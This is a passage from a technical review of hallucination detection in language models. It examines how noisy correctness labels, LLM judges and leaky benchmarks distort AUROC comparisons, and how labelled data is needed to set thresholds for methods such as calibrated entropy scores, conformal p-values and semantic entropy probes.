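measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

They state that such noise biases the AUROC. Their derivation assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the bias is larger when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the rule mislabels 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It correctly fails 90 wrong answers but also fails 90 right ones, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong (b = 0.5). A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.65, compared with 0.74 if half the answers were wrong.

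If the marks are better than guessing, independent errors in them can never push an AUROC further from 0.5. Such errors therefore probably don't explain why Janiak and colleagues found a much higher AUROC for answer length with ROUGE-L marks than with marks from the more reliable LLM judge.

### Errors that share a cause with the score

Suppose a model gives six answers, three right and three wrong. One detector scores answers by length, treating longer ones as more suspicious. Another uses a score that doesn't depend on length. The marking rule makes a single mistake by failing a correct 20-token answer because it is long.

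| Length in tokens | Other detector's score | Truth | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | right | right |
| 5 | 0.5 | right | right |
| 20 | 0.2 | right | wrong |
| 4 | 0.4 | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | 0.9 | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | 1.2 | wrong | wrong |

In this example, one wrong label makes length, a nearly useless detector, look better than the other detector. With the true labels there are nine pairs. Length orders five of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.56, and the other detector orders eight correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89. With the wrong label there are eight pairs. Length orders seven correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88, and the other detector orders six correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75.

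If the rule had instead marked a random one of the three right answers as wrong, the AUROC for length would have been 0.25, 0.50 or 0.88, depending on the answer, with an average of 0.54. The other detector would have averaged 0.79. Both averages match the formula for independent errors, with a = 1 and b = 0.75, and they rank the two detectors correctly.

Santilli and colleagues' proof for this case uses the same four kinds of pair. If the rule is more likely to pass a wrong answer when the detector is confident about it, and more likely to fail a right answer when the detector is uncertain, then the answer marked wrong has the higher score more often in every row of the table. They conclude that the measured AUROC will be higher than the true one.

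That conclusion goes a little too far. Shared errors make the measured AUROC higher than independent errors would, but independent errors pull it toward 0.5, so the measurement can still be below the true value. In the example with a true AUROC of 0.80, shared errors might raise the measurement from 0.71 to 0.75, which is still an underestimate. The main point doesn't depend on this. The size of the shift differs between detectors, so the ranking can change, and collecting more questions won't correct it.

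Length is only one possible shared cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another, because an unusual word can raise a model's uncertainty and reduce its answer's overlap with the reference answer.

An entailment test could have the same effect. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) marks an answer correct if, according to an entailment model, it means the same as the reference. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same kind of test. In the BSkyB example, that test separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and caused the false alarm. If researchers used the same test to mark the answer, they would mark "1 October 1998" wrong against the reference "1998", and the false alarm would count as a correct detection.

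### Changing only the correctness function

Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the correctness function. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral). The models answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA in one brief sentence. The seven correctness functions included word-overlap rules, embedding similarity and LLM judges.

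The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function. Answer length came last when LLM judges marked the answers, but it was competitive when the marks were based on word overlap or embedding similarity.

Relative performance changed most for perplexity, trained probes and sequence probability, which scores an answer by the product of its token probabilities. Sequence probability gives longer answers higher uncertainty, and the F1 version of ROUGE-L gives those answers lower marks. Santilli and colleagues think this may explain why sequence probability ranked so well in an earlier benchmark, LM-Polygraph. Probes also learn from labels, so a probe trained on one rule's marks can learn that rule's mistakes and then do well on a test marked by the same rule.

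A change in ranking doesn't show which ranking is right, so they used their human labels for 450 Qwen2.5 answers, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD. The four annotators were instructed to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, accepting extra details unless they caused a contradiction.

Two LLM judges agreed most closely with the annotators. One was Qwen2.5 72B with a marking prompt, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree. ROUGE-L recall, which ignores extra words in the answer, came third. The detectors' rankings were also more stable across these three functions than across the other functions.

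There is good evidence that length distorted the word-overlap results. The evidence on whether the judges' ranking is correct is less direct, because it relies on how well the judges agreed with people about one model's answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

Ilia and Aziz come closer to a direct test. They ranked seven uncertainty methods using automatic correctness functions and compared those rankings with one based on human labels. Unreliable functions lowered the best method's AUROC the most and the middle method's somewhat less, while the worst method's stayed about the same or even rose. With functions whose F1 score was below 0.3, the worst method ranked between second and fourth instead of seventh. Noise could explain some of this, since an uninformative function would rank every method fourth on average.

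Researchers can also try to remove the effect of length from the scores. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that length bias remains even in measures meant to adjust for length, such as perplexity. Its correction, which needs no labels, fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the answer's length, then keeps only the part of the score that the line doesn't explain. But if a model really writes longer answers when it is wrong, the correction removes that real signal along with the bias.

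### One model as both judge and detector

LLM judges reduce the length problem, but they could inflate a detector's AUROC in another way. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could happen if the same model marks the answers and helps calculate the uncertainty score, because the errors in the two are likely to be correlated. They expect the effect to be limited, since judges make relatively few errors.

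P(True) is an obvious example, since the model rates its own answer. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer a high probability of being true. Lee and colleagues found that judge models sometimes go by their own answer instead of the reference. If the same model acts as judge and does this, it marks "Sydney" correct, and the high P(True) score looks justified.

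Models from one family may share errors too. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B judged answers from Qwen2.5 7B, including all 450 in the human study. The agreement with annotators suggests that this did little harm there. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that judges might respond to vocabulary or writing style, as might detectors based on a model's stated confidence. This shared influence would be harder to notice than one from length.

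### Picking the rule that suits a method

Since rankings depend on the correctness function, researchers could make a method look better by choosing a function that favors it. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much difference this could make. They first recorded how often each method finished in the top three, using the average result from several LLM judges as the standard. They then searched for the correctness function and settings that most improved each method's ranking.

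| Method | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| Log-probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Least probable token | 13% | 50% |
| Naive sequence entropy | 0% | 19% |

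With a well-chosen rule, answer length reached the top three as often as length-normalized semantic entropy did with the averaged judges. Even without cheating, a researcher who tries several common rules and reports the one with the clearest results would get some of the same advantage.

The increases exaggerate the effect of bias in the rules, because picking the best of several noisy results helps any method. Even with averaged judges (first column), answer length made the top three more often than P(True) or semantic entropy without normalization. Length did better here than in the results of Santilli and colleagues, though the models, datasets and competing methods all differed.

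Some faults in the labels came from the scoring software. Common implementations of ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, return zero if the answer or the reference is one word long. BLEU does the same for texts shorter than four words. Most of the reference answers were one or two words, so a perfect answer could score zero and be labeled wrong.

Some of the reference answers were also faulty. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and the stored answer is "(Wild) at", presumably "(Wild) Cat" with the C missing. Another asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The accepted answers include "County of Sutherland" and other names for the Scottish district,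 but not the actor's full name. A third asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

### Averaging judges, and tasks that don't need them

Ielanskyi and colleagues' main remedy is to run several judges that differ in model, prompt and temperature, calculate the AUROC separately from each judge's labels, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, an uncertainty of about ±0.08. Many published differences between detectors are smaller than that. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

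Many researchers still use one judge. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), for example, takes its correctness labels from GPT-4o mini alone.

Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. We would also expect the halving seen with four judges from averaging four random draws from any set of results, so it is evidence that the estimate is steadier but doesn't show that it is more accurate.

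They therefore tried tasks where a program can check the result exactly, either by running unit tests on completed code or by checking whether a piece of constrained writing meets the stated requirements. These tasks were also hard for LLM judges. In constrained writing, a good response can mean something completely different from the reference, and only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt ranked the detectors in roughly the same order as the exact check.

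Two other tests avoid faulty marks because they don't involve marking responses. One includes questions that have no answer in the supplied passage, or no known answer, and checks whether uncertainty is higher for these. The other shuffles a growing share of the words in a passage and checks whether uncertainty rises. Neither measures hallucination directly, since a model with high uncertainty about a scrambled passage may still have low uncertainty when it gets a date wrong.

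Ielanskyi and colleagues combined all the results using Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each test of two methods on one model and dataset counts as a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one of winning a game. The ratings make it easy to compare methods across many experiments, though a win by 0.001 counts the same as a win by 0.2.

No method was best everywhere. P(True) didn't excel at anything, while Eigenscore and the log-probability of the most likely answer did well on code. Answer length was very good at detecting shuffled passages. The paper also concludes that length normalization hurt performance in practically every setting except shuffled passages, but in its own table of top-three finishes, normalized semantic entropy did much better than the unnormalized version on question answering.

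### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Correct labels can still give a misleading AUROC if the benchmark makes them easy to guess. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that this explains much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of them on 11 more models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

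They say that in four of the datasets, both the right answer and a hallucinated one appear in the prompt. A detector that reads the model's internal states could then detect differences in wording rather than uncertainty. As a control, they used a program that compares only the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

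The paper flags a detector's result as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the control's. This rule is questionable because the control has the reference answer and most detectors don't, which makes the control more like a correctness function than a detector. The control also scored 0.77 on HaluBench, one of the two datasets that supposedly don't have the problem, although the paper elsewhere gives its score as about 0.50 on both.

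Their best evidence comes from a different experiment, with DRIFT, a classifier they designed. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 in the original format but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses.

DRIFT compares the model's internal states at four upper layers and learns from labelled examples which differences indicate a hallucination. SAPLMA, an older classifier, uses the state at the last token in a single layer. The table shows how these two and several other methods performed with Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA and on the two datasets without answers in the prompt.

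| Method | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Classifier on token-probability statistics | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Probe for semantic entropy, their design | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Probe for semantic entropy, earlier design | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
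| Average token log-probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Across all 12 models, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA averaged 0.71 and DRIFT 0.67. A simpler version of DRIFT that joins the internal states without comparing them did slightly better on both benchmarks, so comparing layers doesn't seem to add anything. SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best TruthfulQA results with only about 250 labelled examples.

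Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the consistent exceptions among detectors that mostly perform near chance, although neither beat chance on RAGTruth. According to the paper, an LLM judge labelled HaluBench, while human experts labelled RAGTruth. A classifier trained and tested on one judge's labels may partly learn that judge's labelling patterns, which is the shared bias that Santilli and colleagues warn about. The success of a simple wording comparison on HaluBench is consistent with this. DRIFT also did badly when trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.31.

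The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table lists one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The method at 0.78 is a trained classifier that uses how much the internal states vary across ten sampled responses. If that figure is right, variation between samples was the most useful signal on the hardest dataset.

### Whether the controls were fair to entropy

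The entropy-based methods did poorly in these tests, but the experiments are weak evidence against semantic entropy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used probes that predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states, rather than using semantic entropy directly as a detector, so a low AUROC could mean that the probe predicted the entropy badly.

The sampling may also have failed. The paper's methods section describes ten random samples per prompt, but its appendix lists a temperature of 0 for all text generation. At that temperature the model always picks the most probable token, so the ten samples would be identical and the semantic entropy would be zero for every question. SelfCheckGPT and Eigenscore would fail too, because both depend on differences between samples. Eigenscore had an AUROC of 0.50 on four of the six datasets, as expected if the samples were identical.

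The TruthfulQA test set has 817 right answers and 817 wrong ones, apparently one of each for every question. Semantic entropy scores the question, so both answers get the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the method identifies the questions a model can't answer.

The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat with little variation. The classifier that did well on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, so it usually rated the misconceptions as less likely to be hallucinations than the true answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of their overall ratings because they couldn't tell what kind of uncertainty its errors reflect.

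RAGTruth and HaluBench have a different limitation. Their labels are for existing responses, so Llama 3.3 was probably processing text that other models had written. Its entropy would then measure its own uncertainty about the question rather than that of the model that wrote the response. Manakul and colleagues had the same problem when they used LLaMA to score GPT-3's text.

The same doubt applies to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's explanation for why probability-based methods fail. They found almost no difference in average token probability between hallucinated and supported responses, less than 0.01 nats, and inferred that models give wrong tokens high probability. That may be true of some errors, but testing it would require the token probabilities from the model that made those errors.

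## What labelled data does it take to turn a score into a flag?

Researchers need at least a few hundred labelled right answers from a task to set a threshold with a known false alarm rate. They also need labelled wrong answers to measure what share of errors the flag catches, and an estimate of how common errors are to work out how often a flagged answer is wrong. They can now calculate scores and train some detectors without labels, but they still need labels to find out how a threshold will perform.

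### Thresholds and base rates

Even a high AUROC leaves open where to draw the line. There are several ways to choose a threshold:

- Flag the 10% of answers with the highest scores. This takes no labels, but gives no idea how many of the alarms are right.
- Limit false alarms to 10%. This takes a set of labelled right answers, with the threshold placed so that only a tenth of them score above it.
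- Catch 80% of errors. This takes labelled wrong answers.

More labels make the threshold more reliable. If a threshold flags 10% of 300 labelled right answers, it will probably flag between 7% and 13% of right answers to similar questions. With 50 labelled right answers, the range is about 2% to 18%. Wrong answers are harder to collect when errors are rare. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, labelling 1,000 answers yields only about 50 errors.

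Knowing both of these rates still doesn't tell a user how far to trust an alarm. Suppose a flag catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly marks 20% of right ones. Here is what happens with 1,000 answers:

| | 40% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 320 of 400 | 40 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 of 600 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 73% | 17% |

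The two columns have the same detector, threshold and AUROC, and differ only in the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Real base rates vary even more. Across the 80 combinations of model and dataset that Villani and colleagues tested, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 4% to 78%. Of the answers our detector flagged, 14% would be wrong at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

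Estimating the base rate on a new task takes labelled answers from that task, because the share of answers flagged is not enough to determine it. The flag marks 44% of all answers in the first column and 23% in the second, so a user who sees 23% could infer that about 5% of the answers are wrong. That inference holds only if the flag still catches 80% of errors and marks 20% of right answers on the new task. If it marked 23% of right answers instead, the user would see the same number of alarms with no errors at all. With a random sample of 400 labelled answers, an estimated base rate of 5% has a margin of about two points, which puts the share of alarms that are right between 11% and 23%.

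### How the Calibrated Entropy Score works

The Calibrated Entropy Score compares the token entropies of a new answer with those of answers already labelled as right. Villani and colleagues calculate it in these steps:

1. The model answers a set of calibration questions, and a program records the entropy at each token.
2. A person or an LLM judge labels the answers, and the program discards the hallucinated ones.
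3. The program pools the token entropies of the remaining answers. This gives a reference distribution F, where F(z) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of z or less.
4. For a new answer, the program looks up the mean and the maximum token entropy in the reference distribution and combines the two results:

CES = √(F(mean) × F(maximum))

5. If the score is above a threshold, the program flags the answer.

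For example, suppose the reference contains ten tokens with entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 nats. A new answer has four tokens, with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4. The mean is 0.5, and seven of the ten reference tokens are at or below that, so F(mean) is 0.7. The maximum is 1.4, so F(maximum) is 0.9. The score is √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.79. If all four tokens had an entropy of 0.5, the mean would be the same but the score would be 0.70. Including the maximum raises the score when the model is uncertain about a single token, even if the mean stays the same.

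The researchers describe this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new answer's entropies come from the reference distribution, and a high score is evidence against it. They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of this kind that measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It did much worse, and they say short answers contain too few tokens for it.

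The reference distribution describes single tokens rather than whole answers, so a score of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of correct answers scored lower. It also doesn't mean that the answer has a 79% chance of being wrong.

### The error guarantees and their assumptions

One guarantee concerns the reference distribution. To get within a distance ε of the true distribution with probability 1 − δ, it takes at most

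ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

right answers. The distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Getting within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 right answers, and getting within 0.10 takes 185. This is a worst case, since longer answers contribute more tokens. In a typical experiment with 500 answers and a hallucination rate of 27%, 365 right answers remain, enough for a distance of about 0.07. The thing to be detected is not much bigger than that. Between right and hallucinated answers, the median distance was 0.10.

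A second guarantee limits false alarms. For an answer of m tokens, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²)

where μ₀ is the mean token entropy of right answers, μ is a higher value that determines the threshold, and d is the size of the vocabulary. This falls quickly as answers get longer, but it starts very high. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and μ half a nat above μ₀, the limit for a ten-token answer is 95%, which is useless. It doesn't fall below 5% until an answer has 645 tokens. The median answer in these experiments had between 4 and 15 tokens, depending on the model and dataset.

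A similar limit applies to missed errors. For both kinds of error to shrink to zero, the theorem requires hallucinated tokens to have a higher mean and a higher maximum entropy than the tokens of right answers. The condition on the maximum is doubtful in practice, because a right answer can have very high entropy at a point where many different words would fit.

All of these guarantees assume that the token entropies in a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. They tested it by measuring the correlation between each token's entropy and the next one's in 18,705 answers. The median correlation was only 0.06, and in 80.5% of the answers the correlation was within the range expected by chance.

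That check is weaker than it sounds. If the assumption held, about 95% of the answers should fall within the range. The range is also wide for short answers, about ±0.62 for ten tokens, so many answers whose tokens are dependent would still fall within it. And the correlation between neighbouring tokens can't be used to tell whether some right answers have higher entropy throughout, for instance because the question allows many wordings.

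To confirm the error limits, the researchers built artificial answers of up to 5,000 tokens by drawing entropies at random from pools of real ones. Both error rates were about 30% to 40% at ten tokens and fell below 0.1% by 1,000. Because the random draws were independent by design, this confirms the mathematics but doesn't test the assumption that entropies in real answers are independent.

### Results with and without labels

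Villani and colleagues tested ten models, six of them open and four from OpenAI, on eight datasets of questions about trivia, biomedicine, reading passages and maths. Each combination had about 500 answers, labelled by an LLM judge. These are the median AUROCs over the 80 combinations:

| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Embedding regression | 0.665 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score, with labels | 0.653 |
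| Calibrated Entropy Score, without labels | 0.653 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.652 |
| Kernel language entropy (three versions) | 0.647–0.651 |
| Answer length | 0.562 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with labels | 0.555 |

The new score ranked answers about as well as kernel language entropy, which takes ten extra samples per question. It was consistently but only very slightly better across experiments than a plain average of the token entropies, which also takes a single answer and needs no calibration.

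The version without labels skips the second step and pools the tokens of all the answers, including hallucinated ones. The paper proves that this adds at most the hallucination rate to the error in the reference distribution. At the median rate of 27%, that bound is almost three times the typical distance between right and hallucinated answers, which is 0.10. The real error is much smaller, because if 27% of the pooled tokens come from a distribution that is 0.10 away, the pool is off by only about 0.03.

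When the researchers replaced half of the reference tokens with tokens from hallucinated answers, the median AUROC went from 0.6531 to 0.6533. Flipping half of the calibration labels at random made no difference either. They conclude that the method performs just as well with unreliable labels.

That holds for ranking, but AUROC is an insensitive test of it. The reference distribution never reverses the order of two entropies, so if the score used only the mean, changing the reference distribution would leave the AUROC essentially unchanged, however bad the labels were. The reference affects the ranking only through the balance between the mean and the maximum.

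The paper suggests choosing a threshold by setting some samples aside, plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate, and picking the value that catches the most errors within an acceptable false alarm rate. That plot requires labels for both right and wrong answers, so even the version that is otherwise label-free needs labels before it can produce a flag with known error rates.

### Are the scores comparable across models and tasks?

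The paper's experiments don't test its claim that scores are comparable across models and tasks without recalibrating the threshold. Each AUROC compares answers from one model on one dataset, so it doesn't show how well a shared threshold would work. The researchers also built a new reference distribution for each of the 80 combinations, using the same answers on which they then measured the AUROC. Reusing the answers probably made little difference, because the AUROC is so insensitive to the reference.

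There is also a reason to doubt the claim, which is that the score depends on length. A longer answer has more chances to include a high-entropy token, so its maximum tends to be higher even if nothing is wrong. Its mean, on the other hand, varies less. The ten-token reference from the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that right answers really do consist of independent draws from it:

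| Threshold | Two-token right answers flagged | 200-token right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37% | nearly all |
| 0.90 | 7% | none |

These figures are only an illustration, because real reference distributions are smoother. But even under the paper's assumptions, two tasks with different answer lengths could have very different false alarm rates at the same threshold. To test this directly, researchers could set the threshold on one model and dataset, then report false alarms and missed errors on other models and datasets.

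### Calibrating on whole questions

The length problem is smaller if the calibration set contains scores for whole questions instead of tokens. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, do this with what statisticians call a conformal p-value. They collect questions that a model answers correctly, calculate an uncertainty score for each, and compare the score of a new question with them:

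p = (1 + calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + calibration questions)

If 19 of 999 calibration questions have scores at least as high as the new question's, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

This controls false alarms because, if the new question is also one that the model answers correctly and it comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The chance of it being in the top 20 is therefore 2%. This reasoning relies on exchangeability, which means that the order in which the questions arrived carries no information. It doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution.

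Exchangeability fails if something changes between calibration and use. The new questions might be about law when the calibration questions were trivia, or a company might update the model or raise the sampling temperature. If right answers then get higher scores than before, false alarms increase, and nothing in the calculation shows the increase.

Li and colleagues combine four measures of disagreement between 20 sampled answers: semantic entropy, a variant that groups the answers differently, a score based on how similar each pair of answers is, and one based on shared words. Flagging every question with any of the four p-values below 0.10 could produce a false alarm rate of up to 40%. They therefore sort the p-values, compare each with its own limit, and flag the question if any falls below its limit. For a target of 10%, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a further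 reduction that allows for the limited size of the calibration set. If the p-values are 0.020, 0.023, 0.30 and 0.40, the smallest is above its limit of 0.012, but the second is below 0.024, so the question is flagged.

They cite a theorem showing that false alarms stay below the target with high probability if the calibration set is large enough. The required size doesn't depend on the model or the task. For a 10% target, they use 5,000 correctly answered questions to meet the theorem's conditions, though their main experiments use 1,000. They also adjusted the overall level of the limits by trial and error until false alarms came to 10%. Their experiments therefore measure how many errors the method catches at that rate, but they don't test whether the formula alone would achieve it.

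These are the percentages of hallucinations caught at 10% false alarms for Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about a passage (CoQA) and trivia questions (TriviaQA):

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 50.5 | 80.8 |
| Semantic entropy, different grouping | 65.8 | 86.6 |
| Pairwise similarity | 63.1 | 85.9 |
| Shared words | 68.3 | 57.3 |
| All four combined | 65.1 | 88.0 |

The combination isn't always best, but it avoids the worst results. Shared words ranked first on one dataset and last on the other, and someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance which to expect.

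Even with a limit on false alarms, a flag can be unreliable when hallucinations are rare. If 5% of questions led to hallucinations, and a flag caught 65% of them but also flagged 10% of the other answers, only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be hallucinations.

### What the calibration labels cost

Li and colleagues' claim that their method requires no supplementary dataset is true only where reference answers already exist. They count a question as correctly answered if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers have a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. Between 2,500 and 3,700 questions per dataset passed, out of about 8,000 in CoQA and 10,000 in TriviaQA. At those rates, collecting 1,000 calibration questions means marking 20 answers to each of about 2,000 to 4,000 questions.

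Harder tasks need even more labelled data, because the model gets fewer questions right. The researchers could not find enough qualifying questions in the FactCHD dataset, which they blame partly on ROUGE-L. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they used 200 questions for calibration. For one model, that left only 27 correctly answered questions for checking the false alarm rate, so each false alarm changed the rate by almost four percentage points.

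The marking rule can also distort the calibration set. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, so questions with long correct answers are likely to be missing from the set. If those questions have higher scores, the flag will raise more false alarms on them than the target allows.

The requirement for 18 right answers probably also makes the detectors look better. A question with ten right answers and ten wrong ones counts as a hallucination, and a measure of disagreement detects it easily. This may partly explain why semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95 on TriviaQA in this study, well above its results in the experiments described earlier.

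The researchers also tried calibrating on 3,000 questions from CoQA and TriviaQA together. Compared with calibrating on 1,000 questions from the dataset being tested, this raised the share of errors caught on CoQA by one to two points. On TriviaQA, the share rose slightly for three models and fell by almost four points for Mistral 7B. They conclude that calibration data from another distribution can be useful. But the mixed set included questions from the dataset being tested, and they again set the limits by trial. Calibrating on CoQA alone and applying the same limits to TriviaQA would have tested that conclusion better.

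### How a probe learns from labels

A trained detector uses labels much earlier, before there is any score to set a threshold on. The most common kind is a linear probe on the model's hidden state, which for Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

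where h is the hidden state and w is the list of weights. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the probability would be 0.69.

A program fits the probe to labelled answers and their hidden states. It adjusts the weights to give high probabilities to wrong answers and low ones to right answers, with a penalty on large weights. Because the probe has thousands of weights and often no more than a few thousand examples, it can use anything in the hidden state that happens to correlate with the labels. If a model does badly on chemistry questions in the training data, the probe can learn to recognize chemistry questions instead of wrong answers.

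The output probabilities depend on the base rate of wrong answers in the training data, so a threshold of 0.5 may not suit a new task. Suppose 40% of the training answers were wrong and only 5% are wrong on the new task. Even if nothing else about the task differs, a probability of 0.69 should be corrected to about 0.15. This correction requires the new base rate, which takes labels to estimate.

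### Replacing correctness labels with entropy

A probe can also learn to predict a target that doesn't require labels. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train probes to predict whether a model's semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, they save the hidden state from one answer, then sample ten more answers and calculate the discrete semantic entropy, so the questions don't need reference answers.

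One method divides the entropies into a high group and a low group at the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance from each group's average. For entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9 nats, the split falls between 0.3 and 1.6. This takes no labels, but it separates answers by how certain the model is, not by whether they are correct.

After training, the probe needs only one answer. It predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Its results were only slightly worse when it used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

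Some of the highest figures may be due to BioASQ's many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. The researchers think their probe for Llama 2 7B did well on BioASQ largely by recognizing these questions.

An experiment with added context gives better evidence that the probe measures uncertainty. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy had been concentrated around 0.9, and it also fell, even though the probe's training data included no such passages.

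### On and off the training distribution

Kossen and colleagues then compared how well these probes and accuracy probes detected wrong answers. Accuracy probes have the same form but learn from labels of right and wrong answers. When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the two did about equally well. The entropy probes' average AUROC ranged from 2.0 points below the accuracy probes' to 2.8 points above it, depending on the model and answer length.

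On datasets that the probes had not seen in training, the entropy probes did better for every model:

| Model | Answers | Lead in AUROC points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | short | 10.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | short | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | short | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | short | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | one sentence | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | one sentence | 2.2 |

It isn't clear how demanding this test was, because the text describes training on one dataset and testing on the rest, while a figure caption describes training on all but the test dataset. The first design would be harder for an accuracy probe, which is more able to learn a dataset's quirks when trained on that dataset alone.

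The researchers offer two explanations for the entropy probes' lead. Semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so the hidden state may represent it more directly than it represents correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Accuracy probes may also rely on features that only matter in the training data, like the chemistry questions above. The first explanation has some support, because the entropy probes predicted entropy better than the accuracy probes predicted accuracy. On new datasets, however, the entropy probes still detected wrong answers less well than the measure they imitate, semantic entropy calculated from ten samples.

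Later tests also suggest that trained detectors depend heavily on their data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT classifier failed to transfer between datasets. In the 2026 experiments by Villani and colleagues, embedding regression came first in 32 of the 80 combinations, more than any other method, but on average over all the combinations it ranked slightly below the Calibrated Entropy Score. For GPT-4o mini, its AUROC was 0.79 on CoQA and 0.46 on GSM8K.

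### What labels can add

An entropy probe can't learn to recognize errors that have low entropy. If a model gives the same false answer in all ten samples, the training target for that question is "low", the same as for a fact the model knows well. An accuracy probe receives the label "wrong", so it could learn to detect such errors if they leave some trace in the hidden state. (A later section covers these errors, including a theorem on the role of labelled false statements.)

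The results of Kossen and colleagues suggest that training on labels gave accuracy probes only a small advantage on their datasets. If the probes had learned to detect many errors that entropy misses, they should have been clearly ahead on familiar data, and they were not. A linear probe may be too simple to detect a trace of these errors, or there may be no trace. The labels for short answers also came from a word-overlap rule, which would have added noise to the accuracy probes' training.

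Training a detector also uses up labels that could have been used to set the threshold. A probe separates its own training examples better than new ones, so a threshold set on those examples would be too optimistic. Suppose a team has 500 labelled answers, 27% of them wrong. If half are used for training, about 68 wrong answers remain for measuring the detection rate, and an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about ten points. With a score that needs no training, all 135 wrong answers are available, and the margin is about seven points.

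## Do entropy scores carry over to other tasks, languages and models?

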